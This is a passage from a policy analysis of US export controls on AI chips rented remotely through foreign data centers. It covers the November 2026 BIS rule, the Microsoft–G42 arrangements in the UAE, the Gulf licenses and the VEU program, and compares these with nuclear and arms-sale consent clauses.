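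Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license, provided the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can equip a data center in Johor without one, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a license to get the same chips. This gives American companies an advantage, but BIS also has a regulatory reason to favor them, because it can more easily investigate and punish a company based in the United States. The exclusion does not extend to section 744.24, so the American company needs a license if it rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers in Johor.

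BIS did not publish evidence for each country, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) noted. Public reports offer some support for including Singapore, where Megaspeed is based. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia totaled US$12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The Jakarta arrangement is weaker support, because those chips stayed in the data center that bought them.

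A license requirement for the destination lets BIS question a buyer about its customers before any chips arrive, and section 744.24 applies if the customers change later. In Japan, BIS has only section 744.24, so it depends more on what the seller and the operator choose to find out.

Another part of the rule will make it harder for Chinese companies that can no longer rent American chips to have their own made at leading factories abroad. Factories that make the most advanced chips must presume that a chip is a restricted data center processor unless the evidence shows otherwise. The rule allows fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country, such as China, that needs a license for AI chips.

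### Whether the rule regulates renting

BIS has not withdrawn its 2009 opinion that renting out computing power is not an export. The new section instead applies to the chips and makes the data center's service to certain customers a restricted end use of them.

This approach has a solid legal basis for new shipments, because a chip is being exported and BIS has long made exports depend on what the recipient will do with the goods. An exporter that knows its chips are going to a missile factory cannot object that only the factory does the forbidden work.

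A change of customer at an existing data center is harder to fit into the rules. BIS can point out that the EAR have long treated a change of end use within a country as a transfer, even if the item stays where it is. An operator could reply that its end use is still renting out computing. It could add that the end user has not changed either, if an end user is someone who receives the item, because the new customer does not receive the chips. On that argument, BIS has relabeled a service as a transfer of goods in order to regulate it.

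The operator's argument has some merit, but BIS writes the list of restricted end uses, and "serving this class of customer" is no more unusual as an end use than "supporting military intelligence". The argument is stronger when a data center keeps serving the customers it already had, because BIS cannot point to any change.

The operators could also argue that the House would hardly have voted to give BIS a power it already had. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says that many people perceived a gap in BIS's powers over cloud services, and that this perception helped the bill pass the House. But one chamber's vote does not change the law or settle what the 2018 Act means. BIS could also answer that the bill goes much further, since it would let the agency regulate remote access itself, including access to the computers in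 Virginia that section 744.24 does not cover.

### The dispute over earlier rentals

The rule also makes what Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies remotely. They matter because a company that broke the rules in 2024 can still face penalties, whatever it does before the February deadline.

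BIS describes section 744.24 as a "logical extension" of the existing requirement for a license to supply advanced chips "for" companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. That requirement began in November 2023 as a control on end users, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. Its scope depends on what "for" means. If an Indonesian company buys chips and installs them in its own building, the chips are most naturally "for" the Indonesian company. But if it buys them only because a Shanghai company has agreed to use them all, they are arguably for the Shanghai company. On that reading, the server maker that supplied Indosat might have needed a license to deliver the racks, even though renting them out was not an export.

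BIS had hinted at such a problem in May 2026, when it issued guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement was still in force. It added that "bona fide" data center operators need not stop using their chips because of the guidance "until further notice". This implied that some data centers might hold chips that had arrived without a necessary license. Holland & Knight (2026) observed that BIS neither defined a bona fide operator nor said how long the reprieve would last.

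The operators have the better case on most ordinary rentals. They could rely on the 2009 opinion. BIS's May 2025 warning about training models for Chinese companies applied only to known weapons or military-intelligence purposes, so a company could reasonably have concluded that commercial training did not need a license. And if the 2023 requirement already covered chips used to serve Chinese customers, BIS would have had little need for section 744.24 or for a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP.

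BIS has a stronger case where the local company was the buyer in little more than name. The 2009 opinion addressed a provider's service to its customers, not the earlier sale of chips to the provider. If a Chinese company chose the servers, paid for them in advance and had exclusive use of them for their whole working life, it would be hard to argue that they were for anyone else.

The uncertainty leaves operators with a difficult choice before the February deadline. To get a license, an operator has to describe the service it wants to continue, and BIS might use that description to argue that the original delivery was unlawful. An operator that reduces its Chinese business below the threshold avoids this, but loses revenue from a service that may have been legal.

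### Finding the customers

Before the November rule, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described remote access as one of the easiest ways for companies to get around controls on chip shipments. It also predicted that a law on remote access would require providers to check their customers' identities, much as banks do. The rule relies on such checks, but BIS has no general right to inspect a foreign data center or read its customer records.

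An operator knows how many chips it has rented to each account, and few data centers have enough to exceed the threshold. It is harder to establish who is behind an account. A Chinese laboratory can rent through a new company in Singapore with a local director, and that company can rent through a broker in Japan. The operator sees only the broker unless it asks who the final customer is and gets an honest answer.

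Another warning sign is a start-up with three employees, no products and a contract for 1,000 Blackwell chips. Large customers also need engineering support and pay large bills, so an operator's staff often learn who is really using the machines. The rule gives operators a reason to investigate suspicious accounts, since one caught breaking it may lose access to new chips. This threat is most effective against large operators that buy new hardware every year, and least effective against a small company that already has all the chips it intends to own.

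BIS will also have to apply wording that other parts of the government supplied. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS may resolve some of the uncertainty, such as whether to add up several customers' chips, in guidance or in its responses to comments. Until then, the operators most likely to comply are those with the most to lose, and some will turn away customers that the rule allows them to serve.

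### Early effects on Chinese laboratories

The first Chinese reactions came within days. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reported on 19 November that Alibaba had warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers abroad and was still assessing the consequences. Alibaba's AI cloud and computing revenue had risen 53 percent from a year earlier to nearly 61 billion yuan (about US$9 billion) in the July–September quarter. A Beijing consultant told Chan that much of Alibaba's AI-related cloud revenue came from China and that Chinese companies still had plenty of unmet demand. Alibaba also designs its own AI chips, so it has more alternatives than a start-up that relies on rented American ones.

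The rule seems to have affected smaller laboratories sooner. A week after it took effect, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported delays to major models at Z.AI and DeepSeek, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described developers as facing a sudden crisis.

Both reports cite a second cause, tighter defenses at OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, or training on their models' answers. The two causes are hard to separate because they affected the same companies in the same weeks. Distillation can also reduce how much computing a laboratory needs, so losing it makes a chip shortage worse.

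The timing suggests that the rule's direct effect was still small in November. Data centers with existing Chinese customers had until February to get a license, so no operator had to cut off those customers yet. But laboratories plan large training runs months ahead, and some may have been counting on new capacity, which needed a license from 19 November. Operators might also have refused to extend contracts that they might soon have to end. Delays in the first week are therefore plausible evidence that the rule disrupted plans, but weaker evidence of how much computing power Chinese laboratories will lose. That loss depends on how many licenses BIS grants and how many customers stay below the threshold or avoid detection.

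### Stricter measures in Congress

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Other members of Congress were still pursuing legislation on remote access. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as sponsors of the Senate version. That version had not passed by early December 2026, when senators were preparing to add narrower language on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad to the annual defense bill.

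Congress could settle some of the disputes about the November rule by giving BIS statutory authority over remote access itself. The agency could then regulate a rental that began before the rule, require a license below 12,000,000 TPP, or cover data centers in the United States, but it would still have to decide whether to do any of these.

Legislation would be harder to undo than section 744.24, which a later administration could repeal without asking Congress. But it would not settle whether earlier deliveries were lawful, since that depends on the rules in force when the chips were sold. It also would not help an operator in Osaka find out who is behind a broker's account.

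## License conditions on data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The United States was setting terms for rented computing in the Gulf two years before it wrote a general rule. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were on the 2023 lists of countries to which exports of advanced AI chips require a license. BIS could therefore attach conditions to each license, including on who used the chips afterwards.

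These conditions matter because the operators intend to sell abroad. In October 2026 the head of G42, the UAE's leading AI company, presented AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. G42 is building a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE. Figures for Microsoft's planned UAE sites in CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* work out to about 500 Nvidia H100s per megawatt. At that density, one gigawatt would support around 500,000 H100s.

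### Microsoft's agreement with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it was investing US$1.5 billion in G42 and taking a seat on its board. Many in Washington distrusted G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, because of its links with Chinese companies. Microsoft therefore backed the deal with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" (Microsoft 2024).

The parties to the agreement are the two companies, despite its name, and they wrote it in consultation with both governments. Reuters' *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024) reported that each company had to give security assurances to its own government. At that time, the United States and the UAE had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology.

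G42 made the main promises about customers. It agreed to find out who was using Microsoft's technology and not to let Chinese firms train AI models with it. According to press reports cited by CSIS, G42 also cannot use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. This permission requirement resembles the third-party transfer rule for American weapons, except that a company gives consent instead of the US government.

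Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. It could then seize G42's assets in many countries without going through the Emirati courts. The US government is not a party to the agreement, so it would have to rely on Microsoft to act against a company that Microsoft partly owns. Microsoft has good reason to be strict, because it needs US licenses for its chips and plans to bring its total spending in the UAE to US$15.2 billion by the end of 2029. But that investment also gives it a reason to settle a small breach quietly.

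According to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024), a joint compliance committee meets every quarter, and staff from Microsoft and G42 review progress weekly. G42 has stopped doing business with anyone on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US lists of restricted parties. Most Chinese companies are not on that list, so the ban on training matters more for them.

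Both governments oversee the agreement, but Microsoft does not say whether American officials can examine customer records, and the companies did not publish the safeguards. Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing on the deal.

### Conditions in Microsoft's chip licenses

The Commerce Department had more direct control over the chips Microsoft itself wanted to import. It approved a license in September 2024, and *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (Axios, 2024) describes the terms, citing unnamed sources. Microsoft had to bar personnel from arms-embargoed countries and from companies on the Entity List from the facility. The ban covered people in China, the Chinese government and anyone working for an organization headquartered there. The license also prohibited using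 the facility or its chips to train models for people from the embargoed countries.

Here an American company, Microsoft, made the promise to its own government, and it covered who used the chips as well as where they were. As reported, Microsoft had to prevent "access to the facility", which could mean entering the building, logging in to the machines or both. If it meant only entering the building, a Chinese company could have run an already trained model there over the internet, because the separate ban on use covered only training. It is also unclear whether the ban applied to the Dubai subsidiary of a Shanghai company. The license is not public, so outsiders cannot settle either question.

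Microsoft built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of newer GB300 chips. Microsoft described the safeguards in the 2025 licenses as "updated and stringent" but did not list them. Its president, Brad Smith, said the conditions on cybersecurity and physical security ensured that the chips "stay under our control" (Gulf Times). He expected the new chips to arrive within months.

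### The US–UAE framework of May 2025

The US and UAE governments agreed to the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The framework provides for a five-gigawatt AI campus that will include the one-gigawatt cluster. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) describes the partnership as a set of joint commitments to cooperate on critical technologies and protect them.

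The White House announced Emirati investment in American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also said that the UAE had agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of US technology. Diversion usually means that goods end up in the wrong place, so a promise to prevent it would not clearly cover renting out chips.

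The Commerce Department was more specific about users. It said the governments would work together on checking customers' identities, and the campus would reserve its computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The phrase limits who can rent directly from the campus, but it doesn't specify who approves the other providers, what test they must meet, or who may rent from any of these companies. If Oracle took a hall on the campus and sold time on its chips to a bank in Cairo, the bank would be subject only to the identity checks, because the reservation applies to direct renters like Oracle.

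UAE Perspectives, which published the Emirati ambassador's statement on the deal, mentions regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight by both governments". A working group also meets under the framework, and UAE Perspectives' *US UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership* lists officials from five US departments and the White House among the group's members, along with Emirati officials and companies. These public descriptions leave out what auditors may see and what happens if they find a forbidden customer.

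The framework is the nearest thing in the chip trade to a 123 agreement, since a foreign government has accepted duties toward the United States. But no statute sets minimum terms for an AI framework, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear agreements. The number of chips was also uncertain. Sources told Reuters that the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, but the official statements did not mention any such figure (Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*).

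### Chips for G42 and Humain

Until November 2025, the approvals under this policy went to American companies, including Microsoft and Oracle. The Commerce Department then authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. One GB300 counts for at least eight A100s on the US measure of chip performance. If Microsoft used the same measure to count its chips, each new approval was more than three times the size of all Microsoft's UAE licenses combined. But 35,000 is only 7 percent of the 500,000 chips a year in the earlier reports.

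Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor their compliance. The department did not publish the requirements, and people familiar with the approvals declined to describe them to Bloomberg reporter Hawkins in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, so it is not publicly known whether either approval limits customers or the resale of computing power. The same people said that the broader agreements with the two countries contained terms to prevent the diversion of sensitive technology to adversaries.

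Even less is publicly known about Humain's duties than about G42's. Humain has pledged not to buy Huawei equipment, but that pledge does not prevent it from serving Chinese customers. G42's duties are clearer because of its earlier agreement with Microsoft, though that agreement concerns Microsoft's technology and may not cover chips that G42 buys for itself.

Public statements also do not show how many of the 35,000 chips had reached either company by December 2026. G42 (2025) said its approval would speed up Stargate UAE, which it is building for OpenAI, and in October 2026 it still expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating that year.

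### The approved list of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS replaced individual licenses for the main Emirati buyers with a list. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), exporters did not need a license to send advanced chips to UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42, or certain American AI companies and their subsidiaries. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple and xAI among the American companies. Exports to other companies in the UAE, including government-owned ones, still needed a license unless BIS added the company to the list. The change did not apply to Saudi Arabia, so Humain got no exemption.

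The exemption applies only if the recipient and "all end users" are on the list. A company that rents chips over the internet is probably not an end user under the EAR, because it never receives them. If renters did count, the United States could approve every customer, but G42 could serve only the UAE government and other companies on the list, which would defeat the purpose of the exemption. BIS has almost certainly approved the operators here and left them to choose their customers.

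The published terms of the UAE's bargain include investment in the United States but little about who may rent the chips. The rule's explanation does not make a customer list, an access ban or regular reports a condition of receiving chips without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) referred more generally to the UAE's commitment to protect sensitive technology, and it keeps an export control officer in the country. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) also noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American data centers.

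Mattone (2026) reported in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics warned Beijing could end up renting the computing power. The July rule left the EAR's general restrictions on end uses and end users in force, but those did not yet cover ordinary commercial rentals. The November rule closed much of that gap because it applies to data centers in any foreign country. If G42 installed 35,000 GB300s, it would need a license to rent even 1 percent of them to Chinese companies, since 300 Blackwell chips are enough to reach the threshold.

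| Arrangement | Who made promises to whom | Published or reported terms on customers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | The companies to each other, with assurances to both governments | Identity checks, no training by Chinese firms, Microsoft's consent for sharing with other governments | The companies, with government oversight |
| Microsoft's license, 2024 | Microsoft to the US government | No access for people working for Chinese organizations, no training for people from embargoed countries | Microsoft, under BIS enforcement |
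| US–UAE framework, 2025 | The governments to each other | Identity checks, capacity reserved for US hyperscalers and approved providers | Both governments and outside auditors |
| G42 and Humain approvals, 2025 | Each company to the US government | Unpublished | BIS |
| UAE approved list, 2026 | No specific promise about customers published | None beyond the EAR's general restrictions | BIS |

### American and local operators

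To stay on the list, G42 and Core42 have to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) reports that the list itself gives the date as 10 April. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* warns exporters that both approvals expire automatically unless BIS acts. The rule's explanation does not define whether becoming a U.S. company means moving the headquarters, incorporating in the United States or changing the owners.

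The requirement reflects a difference in how easily the United States can enforce its terms against American and Emirati companies. It can fine Microsoft and prosecute its managers, but its main threat against an Emirati company is to withhold future chips. That threat is serious while G42 is still building. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes the region as having placed a huge bet on Nvidia.

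Incorporation in the United States alone could also extend US control over G42's services. As a "U.S. person", the company would face the EAR's limits on helping foreign weapons and military-intelligence projects, even when it used Chinese-made chips. But incorporation would not change who appoints G42's managers, and its chairman would still be a senior Emirati official unless the owners replaced him.

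Microsoft's control in the UAE has limits too. Khazna, a G42 company, builds the data centers that Microsoft uses there. The state telecommunications company e&, which also works with Huawei, bought 40 percent of Khazna in 2021. Microsoft can disable a customer's account from the United States, but it could not stop the Emirati government from taking over a building. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists physical seizure among the risks that supporters of strict controls want to avoid. Seized chips would still work, at least until they needed spare parts or new software.

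The two kinds of operator may also want different customers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October 2024 that the company was turning away customers who wanted to rent bare chips to train models, because demand for running finished models was so high. Microsoft therefore gave up little business by promising not to train models for Chinese companies. G42 told the CSIS researchers that it wanted to build 10 to 100 times more capacity than its agreement with Microsoft covered, and an operator on that scale has more to gain from a single customer that fills a whole data hall.

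### Advance consent for a data center

In October 2024, a month after Microsoft got its first license, BIS created a program that could have made such promises routine. Its existing Validated End User (VEU) program let approved companies in China and India receive certain goods without a license for each shipment. BIS extended this to data centers in countries that needed a license for advanced chips, except those under arms embargoes (Federal Register, 2024).

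The authorization was a form of advance consent, like the one Japan has for reprocessing. An approved operator could receive chips and almost anything else its data center needed without a new license each time. It could not re-export them without separate approval, and within the country it could move them only to its other approved sites.

To qualify, an operator had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it. It also had to describe its physical security, cybersecurity and controls on employees' access, and state how much computing each type of use required. It had to disclose its dealings with military organizations and companies on the Entity List, and explain how it would keep Chinese equipment out of the data center. A committee drawn from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments reviewed the application.

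The operator's government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure. This combined the nuclear approach, in which the foreign government gives assurances, with the chip approach, which binds the private operator directly.

BIS set the conditions for each operator in a letter. The examples it gave included barring people who worked for "entities and/or countries of concern" and capping the computing power provided to such entities or countries. Every six months the operator had to report its inventory, its current customers and what they used the chips for. It also had to let American officials inspect its records on site.

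A company in Riyadh that had joined the program could have bought 5,000 chips in March and another 5,000 in September without a license for either order. If it had rented more computing power to a Beijing laboratory than its letter allowed, BIS could have suspended its status without anyone having to decide whether renting was an export, because the company had agreed to the limit in return for a faster supply of chips. BIS could revise or revoke the status far more easily than the United States can suspend the consent it gave Japan.

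The program had less to offer operators elsewhere. In 2024 a Malaysian data center could buy most advanced chips without a license, so it had no reason to hand over its customer list. BIS expected only about ten applications. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would then have given American cloud companies better terms than local ones. The American companies could have obtained a single approval for data centers around the world, but could have put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one country outside the close allies. A company from the UAE would have needed a separate approval for each country, with tighter limits.

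It is unclear whether the November 2026 rule ended the VEU program for data centers. The rule removed several license exceptions, but the VEU program is a separate kind of authorization. If the 2024 wording is still in force, the program would now also cover the five countries that the November rule singled out. It could spare operators there from applying for each purchase. The program has mattered little to G42 since July 2026, because the UAE list lets the company get the same chips with fewer published conditions.

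Under the 2024 rule, an operator's conditions lapse once its chips no longer need a license for that destination. If the same principle applies to the November 2025 licenses, the July list released G42 from its unpublished conditions less than eight months after it accepted them. G42's promises to Microsoft, and the Emirati government's promises under the framework, would continue.

### The case against approving each customer

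None of the published terms gives the United States a veto over individual customers. Operators and host governments have argued against moving toward one, and their most concrete complaint is cost. A G42 executive told CSIS researchers that "our costs are too high at the moment due to compliance" and that the company was losing customers to competitors with looser rules. He wanted the United States to standardize its requirements and apply them worldwide.

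The company gave no figures, but the complaint is plausible. A bank that needs computing power next week is unlikely to wait while officials in Washington review its shareholders, especially if it can open an account with a data center in another country the same day. The November 2026 rule partly addresses the complaint by applying the same threshold to operators in every foreign country, though not to those in the United States.

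The American government might not have enough staff to approve every customer. The Carnegie Endowment warned that separate deals with each country would leave officials with dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions. Brokering the agreement between Microsoft and G42 had already taken them months. A large cloud company can have thousands of customers, so approving each one would require far more decisions than licensing shipments does. The Validated End User (VEU) program avoided this by approving the operator once and reviewing its customers afterwards.

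Emirati officials objected less to the purpose of the controls than to their instability. One told the researchers that "as a partner we need stability", and others wanted to know what the UAE had to do to move up the American country lists. They also resented being grouped with countries such as Yemen. BIS addressed much of this complaint when it raised the UAE's status in July 2026. But an approval that expires the following April offers little stability, and secret conditions also create uncertainty for customers. A company in Nairobi that rents from G42 cannot read the terms that might force G42 to cut it off. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argued that codifying the security standards would encourage emerging markets to choose American technology.

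Privacy is a harder problem because the encryption that customers value could also prevent an American inspector from seeing what a program does. Core42 sells cloud services to the Emirati government and to companies with sensitive data, such as genetic records. Its software encrypts the data so that a foreign government that obtained it could not read it. An operator can still check who its customers are and how many chips they use, so encryption is easier to reconcile with limits on who uses the chips than with limits on what they use them for.

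Supporters of user controls reply that guarding the building is not enough. The CSIS researchers note that someone can divert a chip's computing power over the internet while the chip stays secure. They toured one of the data centers and found its security consistent with normal commercial practice, but they could not fully verify G42's claims and doubted that such measures would stop a determined government. The UAE paid the travel costs of some members of the delegation, but did not fund the research. The researchers wanted thorough checks on customers and monitoring of how they used the chips.

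The UAE's relations with China make that request reasonable. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed Huawei equipment, but Bloomberg reported that the investments went to another Abu Dhabi fund under the same national security adviser. Emirati officials have openly said they want to keep strong economic ties with Beijing. These facts are a good reason not to rely entirely on G42's own account of who its customers are, though they do not show that it has rented chips to forbidden ones.

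Microsoft's executives warned that Huawei was exploiting American delays to win back Emirati business. Their warning is a reason to decide quickly, but it doesn't show that conditions drive buyers away. In late 2024 Chinese companies could not match American chips in quality or quantity, and G42 accepted strict terms to get the American chips. There is a strong case against approving every customer individually, because it would require many decisions and cause delays. The case against requiring operators to identify and report large customers is much weaker, because G42 had already agreed to do part of this and there are few enough large customers for BIS to check.

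## The three kinds of clause applied to rented computing

Under the published Gulf terms, the operators make most decisions about who can rent American chips. A nuclear-style clause, an arms-style clause and the November 2026 rule would each give the United States a say over a different set of rentals.

| | Nuclear cooperation agreements | Arms sales | November 2026 chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers consent | Sending goods abroad or to unauthorized persons; reprocessing; storing bomb-usable material | Handing over title or possession; changing the purpose | Supplying chips to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to listed companies, or starting that service later |
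| Use without possession | Not covered | Covered if the purpose changes or the sale agreement forbids outside use | Covered above the threshold |
| Products | Plutonium and enriched uranium, but not electricity | Generally not covered | Not covered |
| Who has the duty | The buyer's government | The buyer's government, or the foreign company in a commercial sale | Whoever exports or transfers the chips, including the operator |
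| Test for approval | No harm to US security, with a timely-warning test for some plutonium | Whether the United States itself would supply the recipient | Case-by-case review |
| How long the right lasts | Usually until the goods leave the country or become unusable | No fixed end | Until BIS repeals the rule |
| Remedy | An end to supply and, in some cases, return of the goods | Loss of credits and sometimes of further sales | Penalties and refusal of future chips |

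Of the three, only the November rule clearly covers a customer who uses the chips without holding them, and only that rule does not rest on an agreement with the buyer or its government. An agreement could also cover such customers. The UAE accepted identity checks on data center customers in its 2025 framework, so a government may promise to control users if it wants the chips enough.

A supplier that controls use can refuse a training run before it starts, but has no further say over the model once it has approved the run. If the supplier controls only products, it can object only after training, when the customer may already have copied the weights. Nuclear suppliers can wait because a buyer has to reprocess used fuel before it can make a bomb, whereas a trained model is usable as soon as it is finished. For computing, control over use is therefore more useful than control over products,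 though the two together would be stronger than either alone.

Rental contracts can also outlast the policy that governs them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that large cloud companies were investing more than US$21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the computing power for five to seven years. A seven-year contract signed in 2026 runs past two presidential elections, and the winner of either could repeal the November rule. Chips lose most of their commercial value within a few years, so a right over them doesn't have to last as long as the one over plutonium. It would probably be enough for it to last as long as the longest contracts.

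### Four customers at an invented data center

In this invented example, a private operator in a Gulf country has 35,000 Nvidia B300 chips. The chips arrived lawfully under a license with no conditions on customers, and the operator signs its first contracts in 2027. For the two older clauses, suppose the host government has promised the United States to follow them, with chips in place of reactors or aircraft.

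A B300 does about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300*. That gives it a TPP of 60,000, so 200 chips are exactly at the threshold. Nvidia lists a lower speed for its eight-chip DGX B300 system, or 13,500 trillion operations a second per chip. This raises the limit to 222 chips. On either figure, a Chinese-owned customer is below the threshold with 150 chips and above it with 500.

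| Customer | Nuclear wording | Arms wording, if the agreement forbids outside use | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan ministry running a tax chatbot on 400 chips | No consent needed | Consent needed, probably easy to get | No license |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, 150 chips | No consent needed to rent | Consent needed, probably hard to get | No license if BIS counts this customer alone |
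| The same subsidiary, 500 chips | No consent needed to rent | Consent needed, probably hard to get | License needed |
| US developer training a model on 10,000 chips | No consent needed to rent; consent to take the weights home if the agreement lists weights | Consent needed, probably a formality | No license |
| Local reseller with 2,000 chips and unnamed clients | No consent needed to rent | Consent needed for the reseller and its clients | Depends on the clients and what the operator knows |

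The nuclear wording produces almost no consent requirements because the chips stay where they are. It makes no difference whether the Singapore subsidiary has 150 chips or 500. The customers' products matter only if the agreement names them, as nuclear agreements name plutonium. If it named model weights, the subsidiary would need US consent before taking a trained model to Singapore. Read literally, the agreement would also require the American developer to get US consent before taking its own model to California, since the weights would be leaving the Gulf country's jurisdiction. The drafters could easily avoid this by exempting transfers to the United States.

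Under the arms wording, the need for US consent depends on whether the sale agreement includes a sentence banning outside use. If it does, every customer needs consent, even for a single chip. Otherwise, no customer needs it as long as the operator keeps possession of the chips and the agreed purpose is to rent out computing. But the operator would have trouble arguing that it still possessed the chips if the American developer's own guards and engineers ran a locked hall containing all 10,000 of them.

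The two consent tests would also treat the Singapore subsidiary differently. The United States requires a license to ship the subsidiary even one advanced chip, so the subsidiary might well fail a test of whether Washington would supply it directly. Under the November rule, BIS could refuse to let the subsidiary buy 500 chips but still let it rent them.

Even if the subsidiary has only 150 chips, the operator may need a license. Suppose the reseller gives 100 of its chips to a Beijing laboratory. The laboratory and the subsidiary would then have 250 chips in total, or 15 million TPP. The operator would need a license if BIS adds up the listed customers at a site, but it can't calculate that total because the reseller hasn't told it about the laboratory.

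The operator may not have broken the rule, since a reseller's silence does not by itself make it highly probable that a client is Chinese. But the Bureau of Industry and Security expects operators to investigate their customers, and this operator rented out 2,000 chips without asking.

Some of the simple cases can also become difficult. For example, the Kenyan ministry might hire a Chinese company to build its chatbot, and that company's engineers might log in to all 400 chips. The computing is for the ministry, but a listed company has access to more than the threshold amount. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" such a company, so the operator would be wise to ask BIS before allowing this access.

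The American developer could later run its finished model at the data center and sell answers to a company in Beijing. If that company asked enough questions to keep 300 chips busy, it would get a significant amount of computing power, although it never reserved a chip or chose a program. BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, which supports counting those chips. But the Beijing company is buying a service from the developer, and the developer decides how many chips to use. The published summaries of the rule don't settle whether the chips count.

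Nvidia had started setting its own condition before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company's overseas cloud partners had to meet a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers. If the quota counts chips, the invented operator could rent up to 17,150 to Chinese companies, about 86 times the number that reaches the US threshold. A percentage quota prevents a data center from serving mainly Chinese customers, but it is a poor way to limit a training run, because the permitted amount grows with the size of the data center.

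### What a rental clause would have to contain

An agreement between governments could remove many of these uncertainties, starting by defining access. The certificate that the AI Diffusion Rule required from some chip buyers is a precedent for the wording. According to Hogan Lovells's summary, it treats a rental as a transfer, so no one has to show that chips were shipped.

How much use counts as remote access is still unsettled. Under the definition in the Remote Access Security Act, a Kenyan taxpayer who asked the ministry's chatbot a question might have remote access to a chip in the Gulf. A narrower definition could be "the ability to choose or change the program that runs on a covered chip, directly or through someone else". That would cover the ministry and a company that had a model retrained on its own data, but not the taxpayer or a company that bought answers from an unchanged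 model. If the governments also wanted to cover large purchases of answers, as BIS probably would, they could count any customer whose requests regularly occupied more than the threshold number of chips.

The threshold should take account of time. The November rule counts only speed, so a customer can stay below it by working slowly. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes measuring the total number of operations a customer uses. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, which they can convert into operations.

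If each B300 does 2,000 trillion useful operations a second, the Singapore subsidiary's 150 chips would do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. That is nearly the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) criticizes this threshold as static. With 500 chips, the subsidiary would reach the threshold in about four months. A clause could require consent above either 200 chips at once or a fixed number of operations a year, which would cover both customers who use many chips briefly and those who use fewer chips for longer.

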